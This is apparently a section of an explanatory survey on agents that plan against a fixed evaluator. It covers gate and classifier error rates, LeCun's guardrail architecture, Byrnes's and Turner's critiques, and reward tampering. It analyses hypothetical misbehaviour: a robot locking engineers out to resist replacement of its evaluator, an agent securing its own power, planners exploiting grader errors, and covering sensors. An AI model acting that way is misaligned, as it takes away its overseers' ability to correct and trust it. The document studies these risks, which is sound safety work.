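A separate check withheld the score whenever a plan claimed a change that none of its steps accounted for. It refused all 26 shortened plans and none of the originals, but it had built its list of required changes from those originals. When the revising model received a refusal, it repaired the gap in its next version 47 times out of 54. The number of plans that raised their score and passed the check rose from 1 to 13. No agent carried out any of these plans, so the higher scores don't show that the plans would work better in practice.

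### How gate errors add up

As with shields, small risks add up over a long task. Suppose that 10% of an agent's proposals are unsafe, and that a gate stops 95% of the unsafe ones and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 5 unsafe and 882 safe actions pass. The unsafe share of passed actions is 5/887, or about 0.56%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action among 200 that pass is

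1 − (1 − 0.00564)²⁰⁰ ≈ 68%.

| Situation | Unsafe share of passed actions | Chance of at least one in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.56% | 68% |
| The gate stops 99% of unsafe proposals | 0.11% | 20% |
| Only 1% of proposals are unsafe | 0.05% | 10% |
| A second, independent gate with the same error rates | 0.03% | 6% |

A single gate would have to stop about 99.8% of unsafe proposals to bring the chance down to 5%. Cutting the agent's unsafe proposals to a tenth helps more than cutting the gate's misses to a fifth. The last row holds only if the two gates make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same actions, perhaps because both read the same false record, the second gate adds nothing and the chance stays at 68%. Errors within one gate can also cluster, which makes a run with no unsafe actions more likely, but a run that has one then tends to have several.

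Developers already use such gates in products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see many of these requests stop paying close attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. In auto mode, a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow individual actions.

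The website gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's own error rates for the classifier. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, and it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that last rate is about 9% to 30%.

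## Proposals for general agents driven by a fixed evaluator

The planners described so far each do one kind of work, such as playing Go or moving a robot arm. Some researchers propose building much more general agents around the same loop of predicting, scoring and choosing. Nobody has built one yet, so the dispute is mostly about what would follow from the design. Much of it concerns whether designers can rely on a fixed evaluator in situations they never imagined.

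### LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper, sketches an agent that learns how the world works mostly by observation and then plans with what it has learned. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, worked at Meta when he wrote it. The agent has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to.
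- The cost module gives each state a number, where lower is better.
- The actor proposes action sequences and searches for cheaper ones.
- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

The actor uses a policy for routine behaviour. For anything harder, it uses model-predictive control to search for the action sequence whose predicted states have the lowest total cost, for example by gradient descent. A learned world model predicts the states, and a partly learned cost function scores them.

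The cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are *intrinsic costs*, which engineers build in. They might register excessive force on a joint, a low battery or a nearby person in pain. The TC terms form the *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs and so acts as a value function. It is trained on states from memory, each paired with the intrinsic cost recorded some time afterwards.

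Only the intrinsic cost is frozen. LeCun wants neither learning nor outside modification to change it, to prevent drift towards bad behaviour. The critic keeps learning, and the configurator changes the weights u and v so that the agent can focus on different subgoals.

Those adjustable weights can undo the protection. Suppose a fast route past a child has a task cost of 2 and an intrinsic cost of 10, while a slow route has a task cost of 6 and an intrinsic cost of 0. If the intrinsic cost has a weight of 1, the totals are 12 and 6, so the agent takes the slow route. If the configurator lowers that weight to 0.3, the totals are 5 and 6, so the agent takes the fast route even though the intrinsic cost itself hasn't changed. A guardrail therefore needs a weight that the configurator can't lower.

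The frozen cost function also depends on its input, the perception module's description of the world. If the perception module keeps learning, a number that once encoded the distance to the nearest person may come to encode something else. The unchanged cost function would then respond to the wrong thing.

### What the guardrails are supposed to do

LeCun (2024) divides objectives into two kinds in the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*. The task objective measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives are immutable terms that "ensure safety". The planner applies the guardrails to every predicted state, not only the last, and at every level of a hierarchical plan. For a trip from a New York office to Paris, the upper level of the plan includes going to the airport, and the lower level covers how to reach the street. A guardrail at the lower level could reject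 stepping in front of a taxi, even if the taxi would help the traveler catch the flight.

LeCun has since repeated the proposal. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes a 2025 post in which he named subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails. He added simpler rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. In February 2026 he rejected the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's case for systems without goals. He replied, as quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that a system should be unable to do anything except fulfil the goals people give it, and must respect its guardrails "by construction".

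The slides describe a penalty, in which the planner minimises task and guardrail costs together, whereas the 2026 reply describes a veto, a constraint that the agent must respect by construction. The choice also affects the search, because gradient descent needs costs that change gradually, and a veto switches abruptly from allowing actions to forbidding them.

A second tension involves curiosity, which the 2022 paper lists among possible intrinsic drives. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. When an outcome is uncertain, he says, the system should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. UNISafe, the robot filter, does the opposite by treating unreliable predictions as failures. An agent with both curiosity and such a filter would again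 need an evaluator to decide which uncertain actions are safe experiments.

### Byrnes on the missing cost function

The simple guardrails resemble the failures that robot filters already learn from labelled images. Empathy is harder. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would produce it. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, turns LeCun's brief remarks into a concrete procedure:

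1. A robot records video while it moves about.
2. People rate each frame on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
3. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the total.
4. Engineers freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

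Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they thank it constantly. The first four ratings would each be 10 and the rating for pain would be 0. If every question has a weight of 1, that scene scores 40, while a pleasant evening with ratings of 8, 6, 8 and 3, and 2 for pain, scores 23. The network's ratings are correct, because the people really are joyful and grateful, but the five questions leave out consent and health.

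Byrnes acknowledges that the agent might not pursue this outcome, just as he doesn't seek heroin although it would feel good. But the comparison offers limited reassurance in LeCun's design, where the intrinsic cost also scores imagined states. The agent could find the scene attractive by predicting it accurately, without ever experiencing it.

The frozen network can also make mistakes on scenes unlike those that people rated. In another of Byrnes's examples, the agent enjoys films of happy people, starts to edit its own films, and finds that certain strange textures push the score far higher. The critic can likewise misjudge plans unlike anything in its memory. In both cases the agent searches for high scores and so tends to find the errors, as happened in the experiments with robot reward models.

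Other intrinsic costs might make the agent harder to control. If one of them penalizes a low battery and people might refuse to recharge the agent, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Byrnes argues that removing hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve this, because even an agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell has reasons to stay switched on and gain resources. He accepts that a solution probably exists in principle, since some mechanism in the brain must produce the kind impulses most people have. But he objects that LeCun treats the problem as one detail among many, when solving it should come before the rest of the programme.

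### Why an agent might leave its evaluator alone

An agent that can change its own software could replace its evaluator with one that always gives a perfect score. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) explains why an agent that judges futures by its present utility function has no reason to do this. The agent may know that a changed function would give high scores, but it doesn't use those scores to make its present decision.

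Suppose a cleaning robot's evaluator gives one point per clean room. The robot can clean all day, or it can clean one room, rewrite the evaluator to output 1,000, and then stand idle.

| Plan | Rooms cleaned | Output of the evaluator installed at the end of the day | Score from the present evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite, then stand idle | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

An agent chooses the rewrite if it maximises the number it expects its evaluator to output, but chooses to clean if it scores the predicted rooms with its current evaluator.

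In *Plan for mediocre alignment*, a post about brain-like AI, Byrnes (2023) makes the same argument using the example of a person who loves the moon. That person wouldn't alter their own mind to believe that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon. They would judge that plan, like any other thought, by their present values, under which a paper circle is worthless.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

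- The evaluator scores the predicted rooms. If it scores predicted camera images, the robot can get full marks by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens.
- The world model correctly predicts that the robot will stop cleaning after the rewrite.
- The evaluator gives a correct score to a future in which the robot has a different evaluator, although its training data probably contained no such case.
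- The rewrite has no useful side effects. If a neighbour offered to clean ten rooms in exchange for the rewrite, the present evaluator would favour accepting.
- The robot chooses by planning. A habit learned from earlier rewards could still lead it to tamper.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish changes to the reward function from interference with its inputs, such as the photograph. Using the current reward function to evaluate future outcomes addresses only the first problem. For the second, they propose basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the real state rather than its raw observations.

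LeCun's design only partly meets the first assumption. The intrinsic cost scores predicted states, but the critic learns from recorded outputs of the intrinsic cost. If a cloth falls over the robot's force sensor and the recorded discomfort drops, the critic may learn that a covered sensor leads to low cost, and the planner could then favor actions that cover it. Similarly, Balogh's agent hid neglected requests when it learned from reports.

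An agent that won't rewrite its own evaluator may also resist when its engineers try to. Suppose a robot's evaluator rewards cleaning rooms, and its engineers plan to replace it overnight with one that rewards watering plants. If the robot cooperates, it cleans eight rooms today and none tomorrow. If it spends an hour locking the engineers out, it cleans seven today and eight tomorrow. Its current evaluator scores cooperation at 8 and resistance at 15.

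Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that would not resist. It still judges the future by its present function, but it plans as though that function will also choose all its later actions. The robot then expects to clean eight rooms tomorrow whatever the engineers do, so cooperation scores 16 and resistance 15. The drawback is that this prediction is deliberately false. The robot might strip the wax from every floor today, expecting to apply a new coat tomorrow, but by then it would be watering plants and would leave the floors bare.

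### Turner's objection to optimising evaluations

An agent can exploit its evaluator's errors even if it does not aim to alter the evaluator. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in several posts in 2022, including *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* and *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans*. He considers agents made of an actor, which looks for plans, and a *grader*, which scores them. If the actor aims for a high score, it will look for plans that the grader overrates, and a more capable actor will find more of them.

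Suppose that no sound plan scores above 10, but that one plan in 100,000 is worthless and scores 50. An actor that tries 100 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one of these worthless plans, while an actor that tries a million has a chance of more than 99.99%. Either actor will choose such a plan if it finds one, because it scores highest. The grader is right about 99.999% of plans in both cases. The design needs a grader with no serious errors anywhere its actor can search, and this requirement becomes harder to meet as the actor improves.

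Turner illustrates the alternative with two versions of a son whose mother wants him to work hard and behave well. One version cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work, while the other cares about working hard. The first, unlike the second, has a reason to look for behaviour that would impress her without any work, even if the evaluation comes from a fixed mental model of her.

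The second child's values shape which plans he thinks of. Because he cares about his work, he thinks of starting an essay early or asking a teacher for help. He doesn't search every possible plan for the one that most appeals to his sense of diligence. Turner adds that a thoughtful agent would deliberately avoid such a search. An agent that cares about making diamonds can foresee that the highest-scoring plan out of billions would probably be one it overrates, and would therefore produce few diamonds.

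A defender of graders can reply that a grader only needs to withstand the search the agent actually runs, which designers can limit with a quantilizer or by taking candidates from a learned policy. The maze experiments with CriticJEPA support part of this reply and part of Turner's position. The way proposals were generated mattered a great deal, as Turner would expect. But ranking them still raised the success rate considerably, so the evaluator remained useful even when the proposals were good.

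Evaluation is also hard to remove from an agent that plans. When the second child has thought of both the essay and the teacher, something has to determine which he acts on. That process can go wrong, and so can the one that brought the two ideas to mind. Turner accepts this in another post, *Alignment Allows "Nonrobust" Decision-Influences and Doesn't Require Robust Grading*. He argues that people's values can also misfire on unusual inputs, but that this does limited damage because people aren't searching for those inputs. The disagreement is then partly about how much an advanced agent would have to search. An agent asked to invent a new technology can't rely on the plans that occur to it out of habit.

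A thoughtful agent may also fool itself because a plan that exploits an error in its critic looks to it like a brilliant solution nobody else had thought of, as Byrnes observes in his critique of LeCun. The agent can know that its highest scores are generally suspect without being able to tell which are wrong, but knowing this can still justify searching less.

Turner's argument is strongest against an agent that maximises a fixed score over every plan it can conceive, and weaker against one that ranks a few familiar proposals. His alternative avoids the incentive to deceive a grader, but nobody has shown how to train an agent that reliably has the second child's values.

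### Attaching value to a concept

Byrnes's own proposal keeps the learned evaluator and tries to choose what it values. He thinks future AI may resemble the brain. Roughly, the cortex produces thoughts, and the basal ganglia give each one a positive or negative value, called its *valence*. A plan is a type of thought, so the same value function evaluates plans, memories and idle ideas.

As a simplified model, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average over the concepts in it. Suppose the thought of hanging up a moon poster is 50% "moon", 30% "poster" and 20% "white circle", with valences of 1, 1 and 0. Its valence is then 0.8. If someone you admire enormously declares that the moon is wonderful, and the valence of "moon" jumps to 8, the valence of the thought rises to 4.3. Moon-themed trading cards and a career as an astronaut also become more appealing, and a plan to blow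 up the moon becomes abhorrent.

The proposal is to do this to an AI on purpose, with a concept such as "human flourishing":

1. Developers train the AI until it has learned the concept, which it will need to understand human language.
2. They find the neural activations that represent the concept, for instance by letting the AI watch videos and noting what becomes active when someone says the words.
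3. They study those activations further to check that they have the right concept.
4. They edit the value function so that the concept has a very high valence, and let other valences fade.

Byrnes chose "human flourishing" over "I am being helpful" partly because its activations are easier to find. To find the activations for sincere helpfulness, developers would have to observe the AI while it is being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its actions alone whether it is sincere or pretending.

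He calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. Step 2 might pick out "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'" instead of human flourishing itself. The edit has to come after the AI understands the concept but before it is able and willing to resist, and that interval might be short. The AI might also oppose people who want to change themselves radically, because they would then fit its concept of a human less well.

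He is most doubtful about unfamiliar situations. A concept like flourishing is made up of associations that usually occur together, and new technology could separate them. Suppose the associations are comfort, health, safety and freedom. In every scene the AI has observed, all four were high or all four were low, so any way of weighting them would fit the data. Now the AI compares two futures in which some are high and others are low.

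| Future | Comfort, health and safety | Freedom | Match with equal weights | Match if freedom counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected but confined | 1 each | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary life | 0.7 each | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With equal weights the AI prefers confinement, and with the other weights it prefers ordinary life. Nothing in its experience determined which set it learned. Byrnes writes that developers would have no control over how the AI resolves such cases and would have to hope for the best. The problem is worse given Turner's objection, because a planner that searches for the strongest match to the concept will tend to look at cases where the associated features no longer occur together.

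Freezing the value function after step 4 would preserve the edit, but the concept's meaning could still change, because the valence is attached to a set of activations whose meaning changes as the world model learns. Freezing the world model too would leave the agent unable to learn. Complete freezing would also handicap the agent in practice, because an agent that values only human flourishing has to work out from first principles, every time, why it should recharge its battery. Byrnes thinks a realistic agent needs to attach some value directly to useful steps, as he believes the brain does.

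Byrnes therefore suggests letting the value function keep learning, so that whatever contributes to flourishing acquires a valence of its own. This creates another risk. The value function doesn't fundamentally distinguish means from ends, so the agent might decide, on reflection, to pursue a means for its own sake. Byrnes hopes that flourishing would still outweigh the means, since in this kind of learning a means acquires less valence than the end it serves, but he doesn't claim that it must.

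### What experiments could settle

Each of these arguments has a conceptual premise, which follows from how the agent is defined, and an empirical premise about what real systems learn and do.

| Argument | Conceptual premise | Empirical premise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent won't rewrite its evaluator | Scores from a future evaluator don't count if the present one judges all plans | Trained agents really do choose in this way |
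| Strong search defeats the grader | If an overrated plan has the highest score in the set, the agent selects it | Such plans exist and the search reaches them |
| Guardrails keep the agent safe | No reward can outweigh a veto | The agent predicts and recognises harm in new situations |
| A valued concept guides the agent | Familiar cases can fit several extensions of a concept | The trained network adopts an acceptable one |

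The second row has the most evidence, since planners have exploited both reward models and world models in simulation. But those planners were far simpler than the agents discussed here, and the damage varied widely between tasks.

A preprint by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, covered in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), also provides some evidence on the predictions that guardrails need. It proves that one type of world model can recover the true variables behind its observations, up to a rotation. Planning with the learned variables then gives the same actions as planning with the true ones. The proof requires the variables to follow a bell-shaped distribution and the training data to cover the possible states evenly.

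On a simulated two-jointed arm, the model recovered the joint angles from evenly spread data with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an agent pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. A general agent would spend most of its time pursuing goals, so its own experience may be poor data for learning the world model that its guardrails depend on. Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to write the cost function.

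Experiments could show which extension of "human flourishing" a network has learned, but not which extension is right. Whether a protected but confined life counts as flourishing is a question about values, and the designers would have to answer it before they could say whether the evaluator had made a mistake.
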